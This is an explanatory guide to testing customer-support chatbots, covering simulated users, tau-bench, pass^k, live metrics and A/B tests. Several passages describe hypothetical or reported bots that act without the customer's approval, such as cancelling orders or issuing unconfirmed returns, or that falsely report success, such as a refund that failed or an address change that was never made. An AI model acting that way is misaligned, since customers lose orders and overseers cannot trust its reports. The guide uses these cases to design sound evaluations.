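A bot might tell a customer in its second turn that a parcel will arrive on Thursday, and in its fifth that it will arrive on Friday. Each reply might pass if graded alone. A prefix test can catch the contradiction if the opening includes the first date and the grader reads it. The coffee-ordering study showed that LLM judges don't do this reliably. The test can't catch a contradiction between two of the new bot's replies, because the new bot writes only one.

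*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) measured a version of this in programming. Six models, most of them now old, revised code as users added requirements over eight turns. In 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, the code lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. Checking only whether the code met the latest request would have missed these losses.

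Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, but their judges labelled only the final reply for misbehaviour. Their result suggests that one step is enough to count bad replies, but leaves open whether it is enough to detect promises the bot later fails to keep. By the time their study appeared, OpenAI had already extended some of its other tests beyond a fixed opening. Before GPT-5.3 Instant, it added simulated conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm that change in response to the model's replies.

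### Grading the path or the result

Anthropic's advice against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls is especially important for prefix tests. If a shop cuts a conversation at every step and requires the same next action the old bot took, it is requiring a fixed sequence. Even a careful benchmark can have this problem. CirrusBench's judge is instructed to reject a reply that takes "a completely different technical path" from the human agent's, so a bot that finds another working solution fails.

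Checking only the final result can miss actions the customer never approved. If the bot cancels order 4472 without asking and the customer happened to want it cancelled, the database will be correct, but the same behaviour might cancel an order the next customer wanted to keep. hamel.dev's guide treats authorisation as a separate test because a valid tool call can still be wrong if the user didn't approve it. Anthropic's example of a refund test checks that the ticket is resolved and also requires calls that verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation.

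These positions are compatible if the shop prescribes only the parts of the path it would require of a human employee. One such rule is "Approval comes before cancellation", which code can check regardless of how many lookups or questions come in between. The bot may search the help pages before or after the lookup. In the toaster conversation, a new bot might respond to "the second one, yes" by reading the order number back and asking the customer to confirm. That would fail a test that requires a cancel call, although a cautious shop might prefer it. The shop could accept either step and separately count how often the bot asks for confirmation it already has.

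Anthropic argues for partial credit, which raises a similar problem. Scoring how far a bot got helps a team decide what to repair, but an average score can hide a serious fault when the team is deciding whether to release the bot. A bot that passes four of the five cancellation checks every time scores 80%, but if it always fails the approval check, none of its cancellations are acceptable. Evaluators can avoid this by following the guide's order, first judging whether the whole task succeeded, then scoring the steps of the workflows that fail most often to find out why.

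## Scoring whole conversations with simulated users

A prefix test stops after one step, so it can't show whether a customer eventually gets what she wrote in for. Testing that requires something to keep replying to the bot. The simplest option is to replay a customer's messages from an old conversation, but those messages make sense only while the new bot asks the same questions as the old one.

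Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp that arrived with a dented shade and have another order sent to her new address. With the old bot, she described the lamp, gave her order number (5120), answered "yes" when asked if she needed anything else, and then asked for the address change. When these four messages are replayed to the new bot, it finds order 5120 without asking, refunds it, and asks whether she would like to cancel order 5188, which is still open. The next recorded message is "5120", so the bot repeats its question. The message after that is "yes", so the bot cancels an order she was waiting for, and a grader marks it down even though it followed the reply it received.

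A simulated user avoids this problem. It is a language model that plays the customer and writes each message in reply to the bot's last one. Its instructions have four parts:

| Part | For the lamp |
|---|---|
| Goal | Get a refund for the lamp and have the other order sent to the new address |
| Known facts | Her name, order number 5120, the dented shade and the new address, but not the other order's number |
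| Manner | Writes a few words at a time and answers only what the bot asks |
| Stopping rule | Ends the chat once the bot has dealt with both requests or handed them over, or after 12 messages |

This simulated customer would turn down the cancellation and ask for the address change instead. Afterwards, code checks that the database holds one refund for order 5120 and that order 5188 is still open. The shop's bot has no tool for changing an address, so it should pass the request and the new address to a person. The bot fails if it tells her it has updated the address.

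Microsoft's *Taming Complexity* (2025) gives a full prompt of this kind, written for a bot that manages support tickets. The prompt is used in a short loop in which the bot replies, the simulated user answers, and the program checks whether the conversation has finished. The simulated user sees the bot's messages but not its tool calls. Microsoft fills scenario templates with business data to produce hundreds of cases from a few goals.

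Two of Microsoft's choices would leave gaps in the shop's test. Microsoft instructs the simulated user not to point out mistakes or change what the bot proposes. If the bot picked the wrong order, the simulated customer would go along with it, so the test couldn't show whether the bot recovers when corrected. Microsoft's main score also has a gap, because it measures only how many of the expected tool calls and inputs the bot produced. A bot that refunded the lamp and then cancelled order 5188 without asking would still get full marks, but a check of the final database would catch the cancellation.

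### Checking the simulated user before the bot

Luo and Gao describe how Meta keeps a simulated user to its task. Their central rule is that the simulated user must express every intent the original customer had and add none, because even a fluent one can make the bot look better or worse than it is if it changes the task. Tone, wording and the order of requests matter less.

Before the test, Meta's system extracts the customer's intents from the logged conversation, along with her answers to the old bot's questions. The simulated user then raises the intents one at a time and stops when it has covered them all. It reuses the customer's own wording, changing it only as much as the new conversation requires. It may state only facts extracted from the log or given in a supplied user profile. The profile also replaces redacted details, such as a phone number, with invented ones that work in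 the test system. If the bot asks for something that neither source contains, the answer stays unknown.

Meta can also start from written instructions instead of a log. This covers cases that may be missing from past traffic, such as spam, attempts to break into the system, odd spellings and very anxious customers.

Luo and Gao require four checks before anyone uses the simulated user to judge a bot:

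- It expresses all the required intents and no others.
- Its answers, tone and emotions fit the original customer or the assigned persona.
- Its messages are understandable and don't leak its instructions.
- Repeated runs with an unchanged bot keep the same task and give about the same results.

A conversation can sound natural and still leave out a request, so asking people which conversation sounds more natural isn't enough. The shop could do the last check by running its current bot twice on the same 100 cases. If the pass rate moves from 85% to 76% between runs, a five-point gain for the next version will be weak evidence of improvement.

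Luo and Gao publish no figures for how well Meta's simulated user does on these checks. They also don't claim that passing them makes it equivalent to a real customer.

### Seven end states

A plain pass or fail is awkward for a conversation that was spam, or one that the customer abandoned. Meta sorts each conversation, simulated or real, into one of seven end states. The examples are the shop's:

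| End state | Example |
|---|---|
| Full resolution | The bot refunds the cracked kettle, and the customer has no other request |
| Partial resolution | The bot refunds the lamp and passes the address change to a person |
| Invalid conversation, handled well | Someone sends advertising, and the bot politely declines to continue |
| Unfinished conversation, handled well | The bot asks for an order number, and the customer never answers |
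| Model failure only | The refund tool times out, and the bot says the money is on its way |
| Missing business knowledge only | The bot admits that it can't find anything about boat batteries |
| Both | No help page covers the discount code, and the bot invents a rule about it |

Two rates summarise the table. The model success rate is the share of conversations without a model failure, and the knowledge coverage rate is the share in which the bot had all the information it needed from the business. Suppose 8 of 100 conversations have only a model failure, 5 have only missing knowledge, and 2 have both. The model success rate is then 90% and the knowledge coverage rate is 93%. The developers need to review 10 conversations, and whoever writes the help pages needs to review 7.

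These labels depend on the judges that assign them, and Meta's own audits at first found its judges no better than chance at spotting model failures.

### τ-bench and the final database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) scores simulated support conversations by comparing the final database with the one a correct agent would leave behind. In one task, the simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The shop's policy allows only one. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. Any route to that result passes, so the check tolerates different wording and different questions.

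This works only if each task has exactly one correct result. If the instructions don't specify which card should receive a refund, the simulated customer may choose different cards in different runs. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked the tasks that agents rarely passed for such ambiguities.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer has tools too. When the agent asks her to turn off airplane mode, she has to do it on a simulated phone, and what she can truthfully report depends on the phone's state. The paper also tested having the agent operate the phone itself, working from a written ticket. This raised GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25. The shop could make the same comparison to find out whether its bot struggles with the task or with the conversation.

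In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released τ³-bench, which adds voice conversations and a banking domain and corrects earlier tasks. Sierra reports that the average banking task draws on 18.6 of the domain's 698 documents.

Scores have risen a long way in most domains. The last column comes from Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, who tested one agent, GPT-5.5, with seven different models playing the customer:

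| Domain | Early score | GPT-5.5, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 61% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 58.8–88.6% |
| Airline | 35% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 64.0–92.0% |
| Telecom | 34% (GPT-4.1, 2025) | 83.3–96.5% |
| Banking | – | 41.2–45.8% |

Models with downloadable weights now do about as well in the older domains. On *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, GLM-5.2 passed 82% of retail tasks, 89% of airline tasks and 98% of telecom tasks. Voice agents passed 30% of tasks in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026. At that point, Sierra put the best text models at about 85%.

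#### Faults in the tasks

Yao and colleagues warned that an agent can pass without doing well, for instance by issuing a return that the customer never confirmed. An agent can also fail despite doing well, as when τ²-bench failed Claude Opus 4.5 for using a loophole in an airline's policy.

Some of the answer keys were wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a page on a cleaned set of the original airline tasks, lists keys that required agents to cancel flights when the policy didn't allow it. Other tasks were ambiguous or depended on dates that had already passed. The shop should check its test cases against its returns policy whenever that policy changes.

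#### Faults in the simulated user

Mistakes by the simulated user can also spoil the test. Barres and colleagues had two people check each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the user. The reviewers found user mistakes in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. The mistakes made the task impossible to complete in 13%, 12% and 6% of conversations, respectively. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone tools, which leave the simulated user less to make up.

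The choice of simulated user still matters a great deal with newer models. In Jain and Sandhu's experiment, GPT-5.5's average success rate over the four domains ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% when only the model playing the customer changed. The standard error of a difference between two of these averages is about three points, so chance can't explain that spread.

Jain and Sandhu also had an LLM judge check whether each simulated user followed its instructions. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had not. The most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, as when a customer opened with his name and phone number. On average this changed the agent's pass rate by only about four points, and the direction varied. But in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call, because the customer had done part of its work.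 The shop therefore can't tell from the success rate whether its simulated customers are too helpful.

The 24.4% is approximate because the same model wrote and applied the criteria. In 54 telecom conversations, the simulated user skipped an action it was supposed to take on the phone, and the judge found no fault in 23 of them.

A faithful simulated user can be cheap. Gemma-31B followed every rule in 84.5% of conversations at about 1.75 cents per conversation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 77.8% and cost more than ten times as much.

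### Repeated trials and pass^k

Both the bot and the simulated user vary from run to run, so one conversation per test case is weak evidence of reliability. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts at the same task succeed. In Anthropic's example, a bot that succeeds on 75% of attempts passes three in a row about 42% of the time ($0.75^3$). A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. It suits programming, where the user can discard bad drafts, but not customer support, where a single failed attempt can wrongly cancel a customer's order.

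To estimate pass^k, the shop runs each case $n$ times, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and counts the successes, $c$. It then calculates the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, and averages this over the cases:

$$\text{pass}^k=\text{average over cases of }\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If the bot passes a case in 6 of 8 runs, 20 of the 56 ways to choose three runs contain only successes, so the estimated chance of passing all three is 36%. Cubing 6/8 would give 42%, but that method overestimates on average because $c$, the number of successful runs, varies by chance.

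The 42% in Anthropic's example is also correct only if every case is equally hard. A bot with the same average that always passed three quarters of the cases and always failed the rest would have a pass^3 of 75%. GPT-4o's original retail results lie between these extremes. It succeeded on 61% of single attempts and solved about 25% of tasks eight times in a row. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 2%.

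Comparing the two numbers can help the shop decide what to repair. When pass^3 is close to the single-attempt rate, the same cases fail every time, perhaps because a help page is missing or the test case is faulty. When pass^3 is much lower, the bot can do the task, but not consistently. The single-attempt rate is still the right figure for estimating how many customers the bot serves well, since each customer gets one conversation.

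Mistakes by the simulated user also lower pass^k. If they occur at random and make the task impossible in 12% of conversations, as in the retail check, even a perfect bot passes only 88% of single attempts and passes all three of three attempts only 68% of the time.

### A test built from 350,000 support transcripts

τ-bench's tasks are invented. In October 2026 a team at Dialpad, a company that sells business phone and support software, published a test built from its customers' real support calls. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, took transcripts from three large organisations in each of ten industries. The construction had five stages:

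1. A language model extracted the steps that human agents had taken in about 350,000 transcripts, and k-means grouped similar sequences into 858 workflows.
2. A model turned the workflows into written instructions and removed weak ones, leaving 130. Experts kept 80.
3. A model wrote 1,800 scenarios from these instructions, each with a customer, a goal, expected tool calls and a manner such as vague or frustrated.
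4. GPT-5.5 played out the conversations, and another model rated them.
5. The team kept the best 500 of those that GPT-5.5 had handled successfully.

Seventeen models then worked through the 500 scenarios. Gemma-4-31B played the customer every time, and a language model simulated the tools' responses. A rule-based check tested whether the bot had called every required tool, recovered from any call to a tool it didn't have, and ended the conversation. Five LLM judges also scored each conversation. To pass, a conversation needed an appropriate ending, no invented actions, no failure on the rule-based check, and at least 4 out of 5 both for following the workflow and for respecting the company's restrictions.

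| Model | Rule-based check | GPT-5.5 as judge | Gemma-4-31B as judge | Average of five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 33.8% | 58.6% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 90.0% | 26.8% | 52.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 25.0% | 50.6% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8% | 14.6% | 31.2% | 21.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 86.8% | 6.6% | 17.0% | 10.8% |

A company that relied on the rule-based check would prefer Ministral-8B to Qwen3.5-9B, but all five judges ranked Qwen3.5-9B higher. Calling the right tools is a much weaker requirement than leaving the database in the correct state, and there was no real database to inspect because the tool responses were invented.

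The judges agreed on the top three models but not on how good they were, so the ranking is more useful to the shop than any of the percentages. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict 84.2% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.524. Laskar and colleagues had no human verdicts to show which judge was most accurate, so the 45% for GPT-5.4 could be well off in either direction. The most lenient judge was also the model that played the customer, which may be a coincidence. The study kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and limited the length of their replies, so the same models might do better in a live product.

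### Simulated and real customers on the same tasks

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* noted in 2025 that few studies had compared simulated users directly with people. Two larger comparisons followed in 2026, both using τ-bench.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people in the United States with 31 language models, all playing the customer in the original 165 retail and airline tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching as high as 77.8%. It was lower with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to those models' poor understanding of the instructions.

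People may have been harder to serve because their messages were often terse. About 29% of their messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. When asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to return an air purifier. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and finished in three turns.

*Lost in Simulation* found that success rates with simulated users were too low on some tasks and too high on others. It tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks, ranging from ones the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to ones it had always passed. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded on 31% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation. Some of that difference is a selection effect, because those tasks were chosen for having failed. Selection is a less likely explanation for the moderately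 hard tasks, where success fell from 60% in simulation to 39% with people.

The average also hid a gap between groups of customers, as the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. A shop that tested with a single standard simulated user would miss this gap.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, who more often misunderstood the task or left something out. A company that studies only simulated failures may therefore spend its time fixing tool calls when its customers need the agent to ask clearer questions.

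Better prompts don't reliably make simulated users more like real ones. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, which made it more like real users, but it expressed too much uncertainty, and its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. In *Lost in Simulation*, a narrower instruction to be less polite did reduce the error for the groups that the simulator had represented worst.

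Even these comparisons may understate the gap, because the participants were playing a part, with the details in front of them and no money at stake. A real customer may not know, for example, which of two orders contained the lamp.

#### Satisfaction

Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. Participants said it had in 71% of the conversations that failed the database check, and they called 33% of the conversations that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may still be right in these cases, since a participant who didn't know the expected result could easily believe a false confirmation. But it only covers the result, so a correct refund passes even if it took ten tedious questions.

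A language model can't replace the customer here either. When GPT-5.1 answered the same survey about the same conversations, it overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and its overall performance by 18%.

### What the shop can conclude from simulated conversations

A failure in simulation is often worth fixing even if the simulated customer is flawed. If the bot refunds one order twice in response to a plausible message, a real customer could trigger the same bug. Simulated conversations are also a practical way to test rare or hostile requests before launch, and to confirm that a repaired bot can complete the whole conversation it previously failed.

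Simulated conversations can also be used to compare versions of the bot, if both versions get the same cases and the same simulated user, with several runs of each. If the shop changes the model or prompt used to simulate the customer, it has to rerun the old bot with the new simulated customer, because that change alone can move the score more than most improvements to the bot.

A fair comparison can still miss a difference that matters. Suppose the old bot asks for a missing order number 95% of the time and the new one asks 80% of the time. With customers who never volunteer the number, the versions differ by 15 points. If the simulated customer volunteers it in 60% of conversations, the versions differ only in the other 40%, and the measured gap shrinks to 6 points.

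It is also unclear how often simulated users and people would prefer the same version. Zhou and colleagues and *Lost in Simulation* each tested only one agent with people, so neither could check whether simulation ranks two agents correctly. Using simulation to compare versions assumes that its biases affect both about equally. That is more plausible for two versions with slightly different prompts than for two that ask for information in different ways.

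Simulation can't measure the bot's success rate with live customers, because the people in these studies differed too much from the models and because the shop chooses how many simulated customers ask about billing or gift cards. Simulation also can't show whether customers are satisfied or which groups the bot serves badly.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The shop could ask 20 employees from outside the support team to play the customer in four cases each, two with the old bot and two with the new one. That would produce 40 conversations per version, enough to confirm only a large difference. The head of support could also compare these 80 traces with the simulated ones. If the staff keep forgetting their order numbers, she can make the simulated customers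 forget them too.

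## Checking scores against live results and keeping the tests current

Twenty employees playing customers can't show how well the bot serves the people behind 10,000 real conversations a week. The shop has to measure that on live traffic, where most customers leave without comment. These are the usual measures:

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction survey | Answers to a question such as "Were you satisfied with the help you received?" | A customer who believes a false confirmation is satisfied |
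| Transactional net promoter score (tNPS) | Right after the conversation, customers rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend the company. The score is the percentage answering 9 or 10 minus the percentage answering 0 to 6 | A customer may mark the bot down for a correct refusal |
| Self-service rate | The share of requests settled without a person | Customers who give up can look as if they got help |
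| Repeat contacts | The share of customers who write again about the same problem, say within a week | Some unhappy customers go to another shop instead |
| Handoff rate | The share of conversations that the bot passes to a person | A low rate may mean that the bot ignores requests for one |

Optimizing any single measure alone is unsafe. Gupta notes that a company can usually raise tNPS by giving up some self-service, for instance by sending frustrated customers straight to human agents. Suppose the shop's bot has a tNPS of 40 on order status and returns, and −20 on the other 15% of traffic, so its overall score is 31. If it starts handing over that 15%, its tNPS rises to 40 even though its answers haven't improved. The change may still be good for customers, but the shop can only find out by also surveying those who reached a person.

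Repeat contacts can reveal failures that the other measures miss. The customer whose kettle refund never went through counts towards the self-service rate and may give the bot a 10, so the failure shows up only when she writes again a week later.

### Who gives feedback

Sunday, the lawn-care company, got ratings on 8–10% of its conversations, but other products get far fewer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, for nine weeks. The users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), which covered 2% of conversations. If 2% of the shop's conversations were rated, it would get ratings on 200 conversations a week.

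The kind of feedback a company collects also affects how good its product looks. About three quarters of the thumbs ratings on Claude were positive in October and November 2024, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026). But in the chats analyzed in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), users' later messages often contained negative feedback, and positive feedback was rare. These results don't contradict each other, because the products and users differed, and a satisfied customer might click a button but has little reason to type praise.

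Self-selection can greatly distort survey results. If 85% of the shop's customers are satisfied, and 5% of the satisfied and 15% of the dissatisfied answer the survey, about 65% of the answers will be positive. *Who's in Charge?* warns against comparing rates from thumbs data with general traffic, but treats trends within the data as informative. Those trends are informative as long as the same sort of people keep answering. If the shop stops surveying customers after every chat and surveys them only after chats the bot has closed, the score will probably rise even if service hasn't improved.

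Software can also infer satisfaction from what users type next. *Reading Between the Lines* could assess about 67% of conversations this way, leaving out those with only one message from the user. That gap matters for a support bot because it includes everyone who read one wrong answer and left. In the MLOps Community interview, Konstanty says that her team's satisfaction measure classified about 15% of users as satisfied and about 15% as dissatisfied. Most of the rest had left without saying anything, and some visibly frustrated users still bought something.

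Her team therefore checks its evaluators against purchases. The shop could check its judge against repeat contacts. If customers write in again no more often after conversations the judge failed than after those it passed, the judge is either wrong or measuring something customers don't care about.

### Nubank's A/B tests

An A/B test assigns customers at random to two versions of a product and compares the results over the same period, so a courier strike or a holiday affects both. Gupta reports these results for Nubank's five support agents, in percentage points:

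| Agent | Gain in tNPS | Gain in self-service rate | Bot's tNPS minus that of expert staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explainer | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Credit limit | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

Gupta attributes the one drop in self-service to temporary failures of requests to the language model. In the other four cases, self-service and satisfaction both rose, so Nubank can't have raised satisfaction simply by handing more customers over to human agents.

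The size of the gains depends heavily on what the bot could do at the start. The first card-delivery bot could only search help pages and transfer customers to a person. Later versions could look up deliveries and send replacement cards, so much of the 37-point gain may come from these added abilities. A shop whose bot can already issue refunds would probably gain less. The bot may also be further behind Nubank's staff than the last column suggests, because staff take over the cases it can't handle, which are probably harder.

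#### Test failures and live satisfaction

For card delivery, Gupta also compares each version's average failure rate on Nubank's tests with its live tNPS. Versions 8 and 10 failed 20 to 25 points less often than the original and had the largest gains in tNPS. Version 6 hardly improved on the tests, and its tNPS hardly rose. Gupta calls the correlation strong but doesn't give a coefficient, and puts the number of versions at 10 in one place and 11 in another. With ten independent versions, even a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.95.

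These versions weren't independent, because each built on earlier ones, with better instructions, more tools and earlier handoffs for frustrated customers. A bot that improves in so many ways will probably fail fewer tests and please more customers, even if the tests measure something customers barely notice. Nubank also used the test scores to drop weak candidates, so it never learned whether customers would have liked them.

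A comparison of two variants built on different models comes closer to isolating one change, although Nubank also had to adapt the prompt. The GPT-5 variant failed less often than the GPT-4.1 variant on every test except conciseness, and it did better with customers. This is useful evidence, but it comes from only one pair of variants.

Across the other agents, the rise in tNPS was not proportional to the drop in test failures. In debt management, test failures fell by only 3.5 points while tNPS rose by 40. In the credit-limit agent, failures to use account details fell by 15 points and failures of empathy by 11, but tNPS rose by only 4.5. Each agent had its own tests and judges (whose accuracy on card delivery ranged from 73% to 89%), so a point on one agent's tests isn't equivalent to a point on another's. Nubank's results support using tests to choose which versions to try on customers,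 but they give weaker support to Gupta's claim that tests also reduce the need for live experiments.

### Other comparisons of test scores and live results

The largest published comparison comes from Meta. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, compared forecasts with results for 489 pairs of assistant versions in 27 A/B experiments. A classifier read each version's replies to 4,832 fixed conversations and predicted whether the user would come back within six hours. A formula fitted to earlier experiments then converted the difference between two versions' scores into a forecast of live engagement. The researchers froze this formula before the experiments in their main tests began. Of the 113 pairs in the last eight experiments, 78 compared versions in the same tier of model capability and 35 compared versions in different tiers:

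| Score | Pairs compared | Clear forecasts | Confirmed live | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | Same tier | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| With the formula | Same tier | 42 | 25 | 0 |
| Classifier alone | Different tiers | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| With the formula | Different tiers | 33 | 33 | 0 |

In the remaining forecasts, the live experiment found no clear difference.

When the versions' models differed in capability, the classifier almost always gave the higher score to the version that did worse live. The formula corrected this because it included the models' capability tier and used data from past experiments. A shop running its first A/B test has no such data, so it should be especially wary of its test scores when it changes the underlying model. For changes within a tier, such as a new system prompt, the formula made little difference, and about six in ten clear forecasts were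 correct.

Meta's teams had also been using five other evaluators, a mix of LLM judges and rule-based checks. On 157 pairs from seven experiments, the best three had F1 scores of 44% to 47%, the fourth had 17%, and the fifth predicted no live changes correctly. On a different set of Meta's experiments, random guessing scored 41%. So some of the scores teams were using had little or no relation to live engagement.

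The shop could copy the method but would have to predict repeat contacts or tNPS instead of engagement, because a customer who comes back to a support bot within six hours often has a problem that the bot failed to solve.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) shows how much live results can depend on factors other than the model. Microsoft replaced two models that suggested code with a single one. Before any change to the editor's display, the new model raised the number of suggestions that users dismissed by 12% and cut the amount of suggested code still in place after 30 seconds by 13%. Microsoft then changed how the editor displayed suggestions and tested the same model again. Dismissals were now 10% lower than with the old models, though this wasn't significant after a correction for testing 12 measures. The drop in retained code was no longer significant.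 An offline test of the model's output would have given the same score in both cases. For the shop, the equivalent factors are the chat window, the speed of replies and how easily a customer can reach a person.

Results from other kinds of product are more encouraging. In *A/B Agent* (2026), a language model graded product strategies, and its overall scores correlated at 0.67 with live results. OpenAI's replays of old conversations also predicted the direction of most large changes in misbehaviour. The evidence suggests that test scores can often identify large improvements but are unreliable for small ones, and that each company has to check its own scores against live results. The shop can start by recording, for every release, the change its tests predicted and the change it then measured.

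### Klarna's headline figures

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. According to CX Dive, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations, with an average resolution time of under two minutes. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began testing a group of remote human agents, hoping they would replace its few thousand outsourced agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that Siemiatkowski also said customers should always be able to reach a person.

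Klarna's 2024 figures don't conflict with the later admission, because they measured volume and speed, not quality. A customer who gives up after 90 seconds can even lower the average time, depending on how the company calculates it. Klarna also reported a 25% drop in repeat issues, which is closer to a measure of quality. But customers who have learned that a chatbot can't help may stop asking it, and the published figure doesn't separate them from customers who got an answer.

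Klarna's assistant still handled two thirds of inquiries in 2025, so it would be wrong to conclude that the bot failed. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first", and ITPro reported that Siemiatkowski did not expect to rehire people en masse. By early 2026 Klarna put the assistant's work at the equivalent of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Siemiatkowski didn't say how Klarna had measured the lower quality, or whether it came from the bot's answers or from cuts to the human service behind it. Surveys of customers served by the bot and customers served by human agents, broken down by type of request, would have helped to answer that.

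### From release to retirement

A new version that passes its tests still has to prove itself on customers, and some of its live failures then become tests for the next one. At the shop, the cycle might run like this:

1. Release the version to 1% of customers. Nubank starts at 1–5% and watches self-service, tNPS, handoffs and errors before going further.
2. Sample and grade live conversations. Code checks can run on all of them, and judges on a sample. The head of support labels some at random so that the shop can correct the judges' errors.
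3. Read fresh traces. hamel.dev's guide recommends at least 100 every two to four weeks, with 10 to 20 unusual ones a week in between. It also recommends a new round after an incident, a jump in complaints or a major change to the bot.
4. Turn confirmed failures into test cases, each with a pass rule and a reference solution.
5. Once the bot passes a case reliably, move it to the regression set, which the shop reruns after every change to catch failures that return.
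6. Retire tests that no longer tell the shop anything.

Nubank can learn a lot from 1% of its traffic, but for the shop that is 100 conversations a week. Someone can read them all, which is enough to notice that the refund tool has stopped working. By the rule of three, though, 100 conversations with no serious failures are still consistent with a serious failure rate of up to 3%. To compare two versions properly, the shop has to assign half its customers to each. After two weeks, each version would have 10,000 conversations, and a fall in repeat contacts from 9% to 8% would be about 2.5 standard errors. Surveys are much less precise. If 5% of customers answer and tNPS is around 35, the standard error of the difference is about five points, so the shop couldn't detect a gain like the 4.5 points Nubank's credit-limit agent achieved.

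The shop should assign customers, not conversations, to a version. Otherwise someone who got a bad answer from the new bot might get the old one on their next visit, and the shop couldn't tell which version caused the problem.

#### The regression set

Anthropic separates tests of what an agent can't yet do, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which should pass nearly 100% of the time. Tests of the first kind "graduate" to regression tests as the agent improves. The remark on hamel.dev that a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful than 100% applies to the first kind, which guide improvement. A 70% pass rate on regression tests would mean the bot now fails at many things it used to do.

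Moving a case after one pass is too early. Even ten passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. When the set is large, a rule that blocks the release after any failure can also block it when the bot hasn't changed. If the bot passes each of 100 cases 99% of the time, at least one will fail in 63% of runs. The shop could rerun a failed case several times and block the release only if the failure recurs. If the bot sends a refund to the wrong customer, stopping to investigate after one failure would be reasonable.

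#### Which tests to retire

According to hamel.dev's guide, how often to run a test depends on its cost, whether everything already passes it, and how much damage the failure would do. A code check that always passes can stay because it costs almost nothing to run. The guide suggests running an expensive judge that always passes only every couple of weeks, or retiring it. The exception is a judge that guards against something like the disclosure of confidential information, which should run before every release.

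Before retiring a test, the shop should try to make it harder. Anthropic describes how Qodo, a code-review startup, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's single-attempt coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built new tests that did. If the shop's bot always passes the test for cancellations with two open orders, a version in which the customer changes her mind halfway through might reveal more.

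### When customers start asking about different things

The shop can watch for changes in traffic by sorting each week's conversations into the same topics and comparing their shares. If billing normally makes up 10% of 10,000 conversations, chance alone would move it by about 0.3 percentage points in a typical week, so a rise to 11.5% is almost certainly real. But it may not be important, since one faulty invoice run could produce 150 similar messages. Comparing the change with normal week-to-week swings is more useful than a significance test.

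A classifier with a fixed list of topics assigns every request to one of them, which can hide new kinds of requests. The shop should therefore also count conversations that are far from every existing cluster. It should look at failure rates within each topic too, because during a courier strike, for example, order-status questions may keep their usual share and wording while the lookup tool starts giving wrong delivery dates.

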